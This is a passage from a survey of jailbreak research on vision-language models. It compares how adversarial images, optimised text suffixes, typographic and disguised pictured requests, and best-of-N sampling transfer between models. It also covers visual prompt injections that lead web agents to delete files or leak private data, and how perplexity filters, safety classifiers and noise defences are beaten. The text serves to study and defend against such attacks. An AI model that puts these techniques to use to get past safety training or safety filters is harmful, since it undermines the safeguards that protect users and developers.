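Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that images fail to transfer because there are so many more possible images than text suffixes. The optimiser may be able to find an image that works on eight models by exploiting a different weakness in each, without finding any weakness that they share. If so, the large range of possible images that makes image attacks strong when the attacker has full access to a model also makes them specific to that model. The researchers stress that they failed to find transferable images and did not prove that none exist.

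### How similar is similar enough

To find out when an attack image transfers, the researchers made variants of a single VLM. All began with the same encoder, language model and random connector, and differed only in how training continued. The images scored about 87.5% on the model they were built on.

| How the target differs from the attacked model | Score without the attack | Score with the attack |
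|---|---|---|
| Extra training data | about 15% | 40–60% |
| Three passes through the training data instead of one | about 30% | about 40% |
| Training of the connector alone before the rest | – | no transfer |

The last row is the most informative. Developers often train the connector first, with the language model frozen, and then train both together. The attacked model skipped the first stage, so the two models entered joint training with different connectors. That difference was enough to stop the image from working. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that how the encoder's output enters the language model matters a great deal for transfer.

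Ensembles did work within this family. An image made on eight close relatives of a target scored near the maximum on that target, except when the target was the model with the separately trained connector. This could matter to a company that lightly fine-tunes a public VLM, since an attacker could download the original and make several relatives of it. The method is of little use against a model trained from scratch.

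### Suffixes and images built on Chameleon

Schaeffer and colleagues ran no text attack, so they could only contrast their images with the GCG suffixes that Zou and colleagues had transferred to GPT-4 and other closed models. Rando and colleagues built both universal images and universal suffixes on the 7-billion-parameter Chameleon, then tested them on the 30-billion-parameter version and on LLaVA-1.6, an adapter model.

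| Attack | Requests used to build it | LLaVA-1.6 | Chameleon-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 8.8% | 0% |
| Image, either shortcut | 1, 10 or 20 | 10.0% | 0% |
| GCG suffix | 1 | 21.3% | 2.5% |
| GCG suffix | 10 | 41.3% | 6.3% |
| GCG suffix | 20 | 7.5% | 5.0% |

On LLaVA-1.6, the best of the three suffixes raised the success rate by 32.5 percentage points, while the images raised it by 1.2, or one request out of 80. The three suffixes averaged about 15 points above the baseline, still far better than the images. But the suffix built on 20 requests did slightly worse than no attack, even though it had been almost as good as the suffix built on 10 on Chameleon-7B.

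Half of the images were a poor test of transfer because they were made with the embedding shortcut and had already failed on Chameleon-7B with its real tokenizer. The one-hot images are better evidence, because almost half of those made for a single request still worked with that tokenizer. None of the one-hot images worked on Chameleon-30B.

The larger Chameleon was hard to attack by any method. It refused 98.8% of the 80 requests when no attack was used, and even the best suffix succeeded on only five.

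### Two networks and a matrix

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, proposed a general reason why text attacks transfer between models and image attacks don't. They argue that an attack on the input data that all models share can transfer, but an attack on one model's internal representation of the data can transfer only if the other model's representation happens to match.

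Their proof uses a very simple network. A function φ turns the input x into a list of H numbers, the representation, and a list of weights w turns those into the output:

f(x) = w · φ(x)

A second network does the same job with a transformed representation. Let Q be any invertible matrix, such as a rotation, and set

φ₂(x) = Q⁻¹φ(x) and w₂ = Qᵀw

The two changes cancel out, so both networks give the same output for every input:

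f₂(x) = (Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · φ(x) = f(x)

An attack that changes x must therefore affect both networks equally. If the attacker instead adds a vector δ directly to the representation, the first network's output changes by w · δ and the second's by w₂ · δ, which equals w · (Qδ). These changes are equal only if Q leaves the component of δ along w unchanged.

A two-dimensional example shows this. Let φ(x) = (1, 2) and w = (3, 1), so the first network outputs 5. If Q is a clockwise quarter turn, the second network has φ₂(x) = (2, −1) and w₂ = (1, −3), and it also outputs 5. Adding δ = (0.3, 0.1) to each network's representation raises the first network's output to 6 but leaves the second's at 5. If the attacker instead changes the input so that φ(x) becomes (1.3, 2.1), then φ₂(x) becomes (2.1, −1.3), and both networks output 6.

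Gupta and colleagues then ask how much of an attack survives if Q is a random rotation or reflection. The best attack of a given size on the first network points along w. The fraction of its effect that reaches the second network is

R = w · (Qw) / ‖w‖² = cos θ

where θ is the angle between w and its rotated copy. The average of R is exactly zero, because the attack is as likely to push the second network the wrong way as the right way. Ignoring the sign, the average size for large H is about

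√(2 / (πH))

Vectors in the language model of the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA have 4,096 numbers. With H = 4,096, the formula gives √(2 / 12,868), or about 1.2%. The proof also bounds the chance of a much better result:

Pr(|R| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−(H − 1)t² / 2)

By this bound, the chance that even a tenth of the effect survives is below three in a billion.

The proof is sound, but it describes two networks that agree on every input and differ only by a random rotation of their representations. Real models disagree on many inputs, and training doesn't rotate their representations at random, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge. The proof shows that an attack on the representation can fail completely on a model that behaves identically, but it doesn't show that such attacks usually fail.

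### Testing the idea on classifiers, soft prompts and suffixes

The first experiment used ten image classifiers that differed only in the random seed of their training. When Gupta and colleagues altered pixels to attack one classifier, the attack worked about as well, or slightly less well, on the others. Attacks that altered the numbers at an inner layer mostly failed to transfer, though those at the first layer transferred a little, perhaps because the networks hadn't diverged much there.

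The language-model tests used soft prompts, which are freely chosen embeddings. Each test optimised 80 embeddings on one model to make it answer harmful requests, then put the same embeddings in front of requests to other models whose embeddings were the same length. The tests covered eight models in three size groups, with five runs on each. The soft prompts overwhelmingly failed on the other models. They were also unreliable on the models they were optimised on, which weakens the result somewhat, because a soft prompt that barely works on its original model can't be expected to work on another.

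Soft prompts did transfer between versions of the same model. Across 13 saved versions of a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model fine-tuned on three datasets, many soft prompts worked as well on another version as on the one they were made for. The representations of the same text had a cosine similarity above 0.9 between any two versions, compared with below 0.05 between independently developed models.

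The researchers also measured centred kernel alignment, which compares the overall structure of two sets of representations and isn't affected by rotation. Some pairs of independent models scored as high as 0.99. Those pairs look much like the networks in the proof, whose representations have a similar structure but point in unrelated directions.

Finally, they ran GCG on 16 Prismatic VLMs, optimising a universal suffix on two at a time and testing it on the other 14 with no image in the input. The same suffix could succeed on anywhere from 0% to 100% of requests, depending on the target. Transfer seemed best to VLMs with the same language model, and the image encoder hardly mattered.

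This is the closest thing to a matched comparison of transfer, because the images that failed came from the same suite and used many of the same requests. Some suffixes transferred when built on only two surrogates, but no image transferred outside the family of near-copies, even when built on eight. Transfer was easier for the suffixes in one respect, because a VLM without a picture is essentially a fine-tuned language model, and several of the targets were fine-tuned from the same one. But images failed to transfer even between VLMs with the same language model, so that can't explain the whole difference.

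### Are pixels data or representation?

The explanation depends on treating an image as an attack on the representation. Gupta and colleagues argue that text is the real data for a VLM, and a picture works more like an implant that changes the language model's activations from inside. They think this argument is most convincing for adapter models.

In the proof, however, x is the network's input, which for a VLM includes pixels. Any two VLMs can take the same image file. If they computed the same function of image and text, the proof would guarantee that a pixel attack transfers perfectly between them. The researchers also count pixels as data in the classifier experiment. Like images, text is shared only at the input, since each model looks up its tokens in its own embedding table.

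Another of their experiments makes the labels look even less useful. They compared how different VLMs represent the same ordinary pictures. Just after the connector, no two VLMs had similar vectors, but by the last layer, VLMs with the same language model agreed closely again. The researchers then skipped the encoder and connector and optimised an image's vectors where they enter the language model. These attacks on an internal representation transferred, although attacks on pixels, which all the models share, had not.

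Transfer seems to depend on two models responding to the altered input in the same way, whether that input is an image or text. The connector is a good candidate for where their responses diverge, and the failed transfer to the model with a separately trained connector supports this. Training pushes two VLMs towards similar responses to ordinary photographs, but it does little to align their responses to optimised noise. A text suffix may also look like noise, but it consists of real tokens, each of which both models have learned to process.

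Results on Chameleon, a fusion model, are also hard to explain. If text counts as data, Chameleon's image tokens should too, so attacks on them should carry over. But images built to attack the smaller Chameleon failed on the larger one. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the two models represent images too differently for the attacks to carry over, but they tested only adapter models.

### The image jailbreaks that do transfer

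Some papers report image jailbreaks that transfer well, including to commercial models. Schaeffer and colleagues examined an early claim of this kind from 2024 and found it unconvincing. Success in the 2024 study meant any answer without a stock refusal phrase, and there was no measurement of how often the target models complied without the attack. The reported success rate on LLaVA was about 25%, roughly what Schaeffer and colleagues saw from VLMs with no attack. When they gave LLaVA the prompt from the study's showcase example without an image, the answer was almost identical to the published one.

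A convincing claim therefore needs a test with an ordinary image, or at least with the typed request alone, and a judge that rejects nonsense. The table applies these requirements to three attacks from 2025 and 2026. *Jailbreak Connectivity*, by Zhang and colleagues, searches along a curved path between two jailbreak images. The table's figures for *FORCE*, a method by Lin and colleagues, also come from Zhang and colleagues. TA-SPA comes from *Text-Anchored Semantic Perturbations for Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, by Li, Cao and colleagues (2026).

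| Attack | Surrogate | Target | Judge | Typed request alone | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *FORCE* | Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL3.5-8B | GPT-6 | 5.0% | 66.1% |
| *FORCE* | Qwen3-VL-8B | Gemma-3-12B | GPT-6 | 5.2% | 74.6% |
| *Jailbreak Connectivity* | Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL3.5-8B | GPT-6 | 5.0% | 70.0% |
| *Jailbreak Connectivity* | Qwen3-VL-8B | Gemma-3-12B | GPT-6 | 5.2% | 78.6% |
| *Jailbreak Connectivity* | Qwen3-VL-8B | GPT-5.6 | GPT-6 | – | 41.9% |
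| *Jailbreak Connectivity* | Qwen3-VL-8B | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-6 | – | 47.1% |
| TA-SPA | CLIP | GPT-4o | GPT-4 | – | 52.3% |
| TA-SPA | CLIP | Gemini | GPT-4 | – | 68.9% |
| TA-SPA | CLIP | ERNIE | GPT-4 | – | 35.7% |

The results on the open models are hard to dismiss. These models almost always refused the typed requests. Adding a related picture containing some text raised success to only 28% on InternVL and 30% on Gemma, so a suggestive picture alone doesn't explain the optimised images' success rates of 66% to 79%. The optimised images even did slightly better on Gemma than on the model they were made on. Testing the starting images would have shown how much the optimisation added.

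*FORCE* challenges the earlier failures more directly because it optimises against the surrogate's own features. Lin and colleagues blame poor transfer on images that depend on quirks of the attacked model. Such images sit at a sharp low point of the loss, where a slight change to the image or the model makes the attack fail. Their method searches for a wider low region in the model's early layers. It also splits the perturbation into spatial frequencies and weakens those that matter to the attack but carry little meaning. This fits the suspicion that earlier optimisers had too much freedom.

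In *Jailbreak Connectivity*, the attacker trains two small classifiers for each target model on that model's past responses to jailbreak images. One predicts whether the target will answer at all, and the other predicts whether the answer will be harmful. The optimiser then favours images that score well on both. An attacker with prompt-only access can do this, but has to query the target first, so it isn't a pure transfer attack.

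Removing the first classifier lowered the attack's success rate to 39.3% on InternVL and 55.6% on Gemma, and removing the second lowered it to 54.9% and 54.0%. Zhang and colleagues didn't report a run with both removed, which would have been the most useful test here.

On the two commercial models, the optimised images were compared only with FigStep, a typographic attack. FigStep succeeded on 17.3% of requests with GPT-5.6 and 19.7% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, less than half the optimised images' rates of 41.9% and 47.1%. There is no figure for the typed requests alone, so it's unclear how much of the optimised images' success is due to the attack.

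Most of these images also had to work on only one request, whereas the images in the Prismatic experiments had to work on many. Zhang and colleagues also made a universal image, which succeeded on 34 of 40 new requests on Qwen3-VL and 22 of 40 on InternVL, averaged over five runs. The test was small, but nobody had managed this kind of transfer across the Prismatic models.

TA-SPA is weaker evidence. The attack starts with a picture generated from the harmful request and changes each pixel value by at most 8/255. Li and colleagues found that, on MiniGPT-4, the unaltered picture succeeded 45% of the time, the picture with random noise of the same size 46%, and the full attack 60%. If each figure rests on the 40 requests used in their main comparisons, the full attack's 15-point gain over the unaltered picture is six requests, and its 95% interval runs from about −7 to +37 points.

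They ran no such control on GPT-4o, Gemini or ERNIE, so the starting picture may account for much of the success on those models. The measured success rate also depends nearly as much on the judge as on the attack. In a separate check of the judging, the success rate was 77% by majority vote of five volunteers, 65% with Qwen3 as judge and 68% with DeepSeek.

Li and colleagues also compared TA-SPA with text attacks. On LLaVA-7B, TA-SPA succeeded on 82.0% of requests and GCG on 40.5%. On MiniGPT-4, they succeeded on 75.0% and 56.0%. But the image attack starts from a relevant picture, which accounts for a good part of its success, and the text suffix has no equivalent. The comparison therefore shows that a relevant picture plus a perturbation can beat a suffix, but not that optimised pixels beat optimised tokens.

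### Changing what the picture seems to show

TA-SPA optimises the image using only CLIP, without a VLM, by moving the image's representation towards that of the harmful request. It therefore resembles attacks that only change what a model recognises in an image, which have long transferred more readily to other models.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SGHA-Attack*, describe a recent one. The attacker chooses a false caption, and an image generator draws many pictures that fit it. CLIP picks out the K drawings that match the caption best. The optimiser then changes the attacker's picture x, within a pixel budget, so that CLIP's vector for it approaches the vectors of those drawings. If φ(x) is CLIP's vector for x, r₁ to r_K are the drawings and the weights wₖ favour the best matches, this part of the loss is

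1 − Σₖ wₖ cos(φ(x), φ(rₖ))

Other terms do the same at several of CLIP's inner layers and pull the picture towards the caption's text. Wang and colleagues use several drawings because a single drawing might tie the attack to how CLIP represents that one image. They report that the method makes both open and commercial VLMs give the false caption more often than earlier attacks of this type did.

Making a VLM mistake a dog for a cat is easier than jailbreaking it with an image. Every useful VLM has to recognise dogs and cats, so different encoders learn to respond to many of the same features, and a picture that one encoder represents as a cat has a fair chance of being represented as a cat by another. The VLM then describes the picture as it normally would. A jailbreak or hijack image has to make the language model do something its developer trained it not to do, and no visual concept shared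 across encoders corresponds to "obey the next request" or "email the user's text to this address".

The difference limits what an attacker can gain from the transfer. A false caption could mislead someone who asks an assistant to check a photograph, or get a banned picture past a moderation system. The paper on the LLaVA experiment looked at ways to make its hijacks transfer. Two such methods already worked on unseen VLMs, but the paper concluded that they couldn't simply be extended to hijacks.

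## Attacks on commercial models through prompts alone

Attackers usually can't access a commercial chatbot's gradients, so they can't optimise an image against it pixel by pixel, and images optimised on open models only sometimes work on it. They can still send a picture with readable content, such as a written request or a scene that implies one. But most of what such a picture conveys could also be typed, so they lose most of the benefit of being able to adjust pixels continuously.

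A pictured request can also fail in a way that a typed one can't, because the model may misread it. Suppose the model reads the picture correctly with probability r and then complies with probability c_image, while it complies with the typed version with probability c_text. If a misread request never succeeds, the picture is the stronger attack only when

r · c_image > c_text

Suppose a model reads 90% of pictured requests correctly and complies with 20% of typed ones. Image attacks will succeed more often than text attacks only if the model complies with more than 22% of the pictured requests it reads correctly. It could exceed that rate if its safety training covers typed text better than pictures, or fall below it if training has made it less likely to follow instructions in images, so the ranking may differ from model to model.

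### The same number of tries in text, images and audio

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, ran the same simple attack on text, image and audio inputs. The attack randomly changes how a harmful request is presented, sends it to the model, and repeats until the model gives a harmful answer or the attempts run out. For text, they scrambled letters and changed capitals. For images, they wrote the request in a random font, size, colour and position. For audio, they varied features such as the speed, pitch and background noise of a spoken request.

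All the attacks used the same 159 requests from HarmBench, a public set, and people checked every answer that the automatic judge flagged as harmful. The text attack had up to 10,000 tries per request, and the image and audio attacks each had up to 7,200.

| Model | Text, 10,000 tries | Text, 7,200 tries | Image, 7,200 tries | Audio, 7,200 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89% | 87% | 56% | 71% (voice version) |
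| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78% | about 76% | 33% | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50% | about 49% | 25% | 59% |

The 76% for Claude is an estimate from the curve described below, and the 49% for Gemini comes from the reported 10-point lead of audio over text.

Hughes and colleagues found that text attacks were stronger than image attacks on all six models they tested with both. Image attacks still succeeded on 88% of requests to Claude 3 Opus, and audio attacks were stronger than text attacks on Gemini.

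The comparison isn't completely fair, even with equal numbers of tries. GPT-4o received its images at a low-fidelity setting, which may have made the text in them harder to read. There is also no way to tell whether a new font varies a request as much as scrambled letters do. Claude's 33% was partly a limit of this attack, since putting an optimised opening before the pictured request raised success to 70%. The text equivalent, a long series of example conversations, added 20 points to Claude's 78%, so text stayed ahead.

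With this many tries, an attack can have a high overall success rate even if each try is very unlikely to work. When the researchers sent successful inputs again, the models gave a harmful answer only 30% of the time for text, 25% for images and 15% for audio.

Hughes and colleagues fitted the growth in success with a power law,

−log(ASR) = a · N^(−b)

where ASR is the attack success rate, N is the number of tries, and a and b are constants for each model and type of input. Claude's success on text was 41% after 100 tries and 78% after 10,000, which gives a b of about 0.28 and the estimate of 76% at 7,200.

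Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes the power law. In tests on open text models, the exponent drifted as the number of tries grew. This hardly affects the estimate for Claude, because 7,200 is close to 10,000. It matters more when curves fitted to a few hundred tries are used to predict whether text or images would be ahead after a million. Even over a tenfold range, from 1,000 tries to the full number, Hughes and colleagues' forecasts were off by an average of 4.4 points for text and 6.3 for images.

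### The same words, typed and pictured

Best-of-N changes typed and pictured requests in different ways, so sending the same words in both forms is a more direct test. In *Reading Between the Pixels*, Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) tested 1,000 adversarial prompts this way on four models. They sent each prompt as typed text, then drew it in black on a white square of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and asked the model to follow the instructions in the image. The table shows success rates for typed prompts and for images with several font sizes.

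| | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral Large 3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed | 35.6% | 46.6% | 85.0% | 48.9% |
| Pictured, 6 pixels | 0.3% | 1.2% | 15.0% | 23.9% |
| Pictured, 8 pixels | 3.5% | 10.5% | 67.9% | 40.8% |
| Pictured, 10 pixels | 6.4% | 21.6% | 73.5% | 43.1% |
| Pictured, 20 pixels | 7.7% | 16.4% | 73.8% | 48.2% |
| Pictured, 28 pixels | 5.7% | 18.0% | 74.5% | 46.0% |

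On GPT-4o, typed prompts worked almost five times as often as the same prompts shown as images at 20 pixels. On Claude, they worked almost three times as often, and on Qwen there was no clear difference. Balakrishnan and colleagues also call Mistral's two success rates comparable, but the rate for typed prompts was 11 percentage points higher, with a 95% interval of about 8 to 15.

Attack success rose steeply up to a letter size of about 10 pixels and then levelled off, so six-pixel letters were apparently too small to read reliably. If pictured prompts succeeded less often than typed ones against GPT-4o and Claude only because the models misread them, larger letters should have kept closing the gap. They didn't, so these two models probably read the pictured requests and refused them more often than typed ones. We would expect the opposite if safety training worked best on typed text, the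 usual explanation for why typographic attacks work.

Damaging a readable picture makes the attack weaker again. These results are for 20-pixel letters.

| | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral Large 3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 6.0% | 18.0% | 74.5% | 43.4% |
| Moderate blur | 5.5% | 14.9% | 73.5% | 38.3% |
| Heavy blur | 2.7% | 0.7% | 26.7% | 25.2% |
| Rotated by 30° | 6.1% | 8.3% | 37.7% | 24.9% |

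Heavy blur nearly stopped the attack on Claude and cut its success on Mistral by almost two thirds. Moderate blur had little effect. The five-point change on Qwen may not be real, because Qwen's score for unblurred 20-pixel text differs by about five points between the two tables.

The prompts favoured typing because they all came from a collection of text attacks. GCG prompts made up 23% of the set but account for more than half of GPT-4o's gap between typed and pictured prompts. They succeeded 76.4% of the time when typed and 4.9% when pictured. A pictured GCG suffix reaches the model as different vectors from the typed tokens, which might break the attack. However, Qwen complied with GCG prompts about equally often in both forms (71.6% typed and 72.9% pictured), so this can't be the whole explanation.

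The gap also appears with jailbreak prompts more ordinary than GCG, which made up 58% of the set. On Claude, these prompts succeeded 42.8% of the time as text and 21.0% as images.

The judge was lenient and counted any information that could help with the harmful request as a success, even alongside a warning. The researchers had also turned off the provider's guardrails for the three commercial models. If a filter checks only typed text, an attacker would have more reason to use an image than these results suggest.

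### Attacks that rely on what a picture can show

Images can disguise a harmful request as well as display it. In *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) disguised harmful requests in several ways and made a typed and a pictured version of each. One disguise used a code with a key. Others replaced the harmful thing with a harmless object or word that the model had to interpret from context. Another required the model to solve riddles to identify the subject of the request.

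The table shows the success rate of the typed version, then the pictured version. The researchers tried each attack five times per request, except for the riddles, where they tried different combinations. The two kinds of stand-in share a typed version.

| Model | Code | Stand-in object | Stand-in word | Riddles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.7% / 40.9% | 8.1% / 4.1% | 8.1% / 12.9% | 39.6% / 13.8% |
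| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% / 8.2% | 16.9% / 11.5% | 16.9% / 14.4% | 24.5% / 13.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.3% / 97.5% | 58.8% / 52.0% | 58.8% / 32.8% | 67.9% / 52.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.1% / 14.5% | 19.0% / 45.6% | 19.0% / 48.6% | – / 6.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 86.8% / 86.2% | 29.5% / 35.6% | 29.5% / 51.5% | 51.6% / 29.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 84.9% / 87.4% | 39.0% / 41.1% | 39.0% / 58.1% | 62.3% / 38.4% |

The pictured version did better in 11 of the 23 comparisons and the typed version in 12. Some differences are tiny. The percentages for codes are consistent with a set of 159 requests, so GPT-5.2's scores of 5.7% and 8.2% would be 9 and 13 requests. Claude's difference on codes is much clearer, at 17 requests versus 65.

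Whether a picture or text works better depends on the attack, even within a single model. On Claude, using a picture made the code almost four times as successful but cut the success of riddles by about two thirds. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the code worked about equally well in either form, while the pictured stand-ins were more than twice as successful as the typed one. Claude may therefore have weaker safety training for pictured codes, but pictures have no general advantage.

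Models misunderstood riddles posed in pictures more often than typed ones, which corresponds to a low r in the formula above. Azulay and colleagues suspect that some of their attacks failed for this reason and might become more dangerous as models get better at interpreting pictures. The developers of all six models have since released newer ones, so current rates may be quite different.

The older typographic attack FigStep worked well on only some of the models. With five tries, it succeeded on 45.9% of requests to Claude Haiku 4.5 and 3.8% of requests to GPT-5.2. Developers may find it easier to train against an attack they have seen before.

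Papers on image attacks often use a plain typed request as their baseline. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (Chen, Dawoud and colleagues, 2026) tested four published families of image attack on five models. On most of the models, the plain request rarely worked, with or without an unrelated picture, while the attack images raised success substantially. This shows that the images have an effect, but it doesn't show that image attacks are stronger than text attacks, because a good text attack also beats a plain request.

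### What changed between two generations of models

Human attackers can vary how they disguise a harmful request. For *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (Van Doren and Ford, 2025), 26 experienced testers wrote 363 harmful scenarios, each in a text-only version and a version with text and a picture. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (Ford, Van Doren and colleagues, 2026) tested the same prompts on the next generation of models. An attack counted as successful if an annotator rated the answer as at least mildly harmful. The table shows the results in English.

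| Older model | Text only | With a picture | Newer model | Text only | With a picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30.1% | 8.4% | GPT-5 | 17.7% | 18.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.3% | 7.0% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.6% | 10.9% |
| Pixtral 12B | 63.6% | 61.2% | Pixtral Large | 55.4% | 45.5% |
| Qwen VL Plus | 31.9% | 45.4% | Qwen Omni | 30.5% | 31.9% |

GPT-4o was much more vulnerable to text attacks than to attacks with a picture, as it was in the comparison of typed and pictured prompts. GPT-5 showed no such gap. Text attacks succeeded less often against it than against GPT-4o, but attacks with a picture succeeded more than twice as often. The gap also nearly disappeared for Claude. Among the newer models, only Pixtral Large showed a clear difference in English, with text attacks being stronger.

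Claude Sonnet 4.5 was tested in both this study and the font-size study. Typed prompts led by about 30 points in the font-size study but by less than one point here, probably mainly because the two studies used pictures differently. In 211 of the 363 scenarios here, the harmful request was still typed, and the picture beside it was harmless. Only 89 scenarios put text inside the picture, and the other 63 paired a harmful picture with a harmless or ambiguous caption. Most scenarios therefore tested whether adding a picture helps, not whether a picture can replace text.

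Ford and colleagues also repeated the tests in Mexican Spanish. Role-play and other verbal tricks worked less well than in English, while harmful pictures with innocent captions worked better. A comparison in English alone may therefore underestimate how well image attacks work for users who write in other languages, though translating the prompts from English could explain some of the difference.

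### Text and pictures written by another model

An attacker can also use a model to devise the attacks. In *IDEATOR* (2024), one VLM attacks another by writing a text prompt and a description of a picture, which an image generator then draws. The attacking model uses the target's answer to improve its next attempt. For each request, it tries up to seven lines of attack, with three rounds in each.

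The researchers compared text attacks, image attacks and attacks that combined both on MiniGPT-4, using 100 harmful requests. MiniGPT-4 is an open model, but they treated it as a closed one. They judged its answers by hand.

| Attack | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 86% | 7.46 |
| Image only | 85% | 5.84 |
| Both | 94% | 5.34 |

The paper describes image attacks as generally less effective than text attacks, but the difference is a single request. Image attacks also needed fewer queries. The model refused text attacks more often on crime-related topics, while image attacks were worse at producing hate speech or self-harm content. Using both worked best, which makes sense because they failed on different topics.

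When attackers had full access to the same model, optimised images clearly beat GCG. On commercial models attacked through prompts alone, written text did as well as images. This fits the earlier sign that the images' lead on MiniGPT-4 depended on comparing them with optimised tokens.

The combined attacks also worked on models they weren't built on. They succeeded on 75% of requests to the fusion model Chameleon, which complied with 16% without an attack. Readable words and recognisable scenes evidently transfer to other models better than most optimised images do.

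*IDEATOR* also reports results on commercial models as of February 2025, but only for attacks that combine text and pictures. Attacks from a harder set succeeded 46.3% of the time on GPT-4o, 64.9% on Gemini 1.5 Pro and 19.7% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They succeeded 72.2% of the time on GPT-4o mini, but the researchers had built the set by attacking that model and keeping the attacks that worked.

*PolyJailbreak* (2025) tested changes to the text and the picture separately and together on commercial models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini and Claude. Improving both always worked better than improving only one. Rewording the text alone wasn't enough to get past the safety training of these stronger models.

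### Agents that look at web pages

An agent is a model that acts for its user, for example by clicking through a shop's website. An outsider trying to hijack an agent often controls only a small part of its input, such as an advert or a product photo. In a blog post about the font-size study, Balakrishnan, Chang and colleagues give the example of a company's IT agent that reads malicious text in a web page banner and reveals sensitive information.

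The attacks that can reach an agent depend on how it reads the page. Some agents read the HTML, the code that contains the page's text and buttons. Others look only at screenshots, and some use both. *Mind the Web* (2025) notes that instructions posted as text, for example in a comment or review, can work on all of these agents. Instructions inside an image work only on agents that use vision.

An agent that sees only screenshots receives both a typed comment and a photograph of the same comment as pixels. For such an agent, the comparison between text and image attacks depends on what an outsider can place on the page and whether it is legible at its displayed size.

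In *VPI-Bench*, Cao, Lim and colleagues (2025) measured how often agents follow instructions placed on a page. They built copies of five platforms, including Amazon, BBC News and an email client. The instructions appeared in pop-ups, chat messages or emails, where a person would easily notice them, but the user had left the agent to work alone. Across the 306 test cases, the instructions were for tasks like deleting files or sending private information to the attacker. An attack succeeded if at least two of three AI judges agreed that the agent had completed the malicious task.

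On the worst platforms, the attacks succeeded up to 51% of the time on agents that control a whole computer and up to 100% on agents that work only in a browser. Typical rates were lower. The 51% is closer to a picture-only result because the computer-use agents relied on screenshots, while the browser agents could also read the injected instructions in the page's HTML.

The gap between 51% and 100% also doesn't measure how much the HTML helped, because the agents differed in other ways. A direct test would give the same agent the same instruction twice, once only in the HTML and once only in an image. Cao and colleagues found that agents were more likely to follow an instruction when it was related to the user's task. An outside attacker who can guess what visitors to a page want may gain more by matching the instruction to that than by changing its format.

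Attackers succeed much more often when they can revise a pop-up after seeing how an agent responds. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports an average success rate of about 92% against defended agents, whether they saw only screenshots or also received a list of the page's buttons and fields.

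## What defences do to each kind of attack

Most of the success rates so far come from models with no defence beyond ordinary safety training. Adding a defence can change which attack is stronger, because many defences protect one input more than the other.

A defence's measured protection depends heavily on whether the attacker knows about it. In an adaptive test, the attacker knows how the defence works and designs the attack to beat it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports strong adaptive attacks on 12 defences against text attacks. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Without an adaptive test, a low attack success rate may only mean that the defence stops attacks built for other models.

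### Perplexity filters and other input checks

A perplexity filter rejects prompts made of improbable text. For a prompt of n tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

Perplexity filters tend to catch GCG suffixes because the suffixes are usually gibberish. Suppose a language model gives each of a request's 20 tokens a probability of 1/50, so the perplexity is 50. If an attacker adds a 20-token suffix whose tokens each have a probability of 1/5,000, the perplexity of the whole prompt rises to √(50 × 5,000), or 500. A filter with a limit of 200 would reject it.

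Chameleon predicts image tokens as well as text tokens, so Rando and colleagues could measure perplexity for both attacks. GCG raised the average perplexity per token by 2.51 compared with the plain request. Adversarial images lowered it by 1.14 with the one-hot shortcut and 1.21 with the embedding shortcut, compared with ordinary images. A filter that rejects only high perplexity would let these images through. It could also reject unusually low perplexity, but then it might reject very plain, harmless pictures.

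Some suffixes would also be hard to detect. A universal suffix built on 20 requests raised perplexity by 3.02, but one built on 10 raised it by only 0.14.

Rando and colleagues didn't design either attack to evade the filter. A text attacker who knows about the filter can restrict GCG to probable tokens, a restriction that only slightly reduced its success in the earlier n-gram experiments. The filter therefore puts text attackers at a small disadvantage, and image attackers may not need to adapt.

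Developers can also train a classifier to recognise attacks or harmful content. Nasr and colleagues used the classifiers' own confidence scores to guide a search for text that would get past them. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against three classifiers and 71% against a fourth. Classifiers that process images are vulnerable too. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, 2025) cites Meta's test of its own safety classifier, Llama Guard 3 Vision. Changing pixels by at most 8/255 raised the share of harmful content it misclassified from 21% to 70%.

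### Noise and compression

An optimised image may depend on precise pixel values, so a developer can try to break the attack by altering them. Bailey and colleagues tested this on the images that made LLaVA output a fixed sentence. They added a random amount to each pixel value in one test, and in the other they compressed the image as a JPEG, which discards fine detail.

Images with larger pixel budgets withstood more noise. The moving patches kept working even under heavy noise or compression. Bailey and colleagues suggest that the recognisable objects and text in those patches may control the model. This would fit the font-size study, in which moderate blur did little to stop attacks that used readable text.

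They used only a small set of prompts, and they hadn't trained the images to withstand either defence. An attacker who expects noise can optimise for it by replacing the usual loss L(x) with its average over many random disturbances z:

average over z of L(x + z)

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, tested noise against an attacker who did this. The attacker tried to spoil LLaVA-1.5's captions and answers, which is easier than forcing a particular output. Noise still raised the model's scores from near zero to about the level of models with specially trained encoders. It moved the altered pictures' soft tokens back towards those of the originals, raising their average cosine similarity from 0.53 to 0.71.

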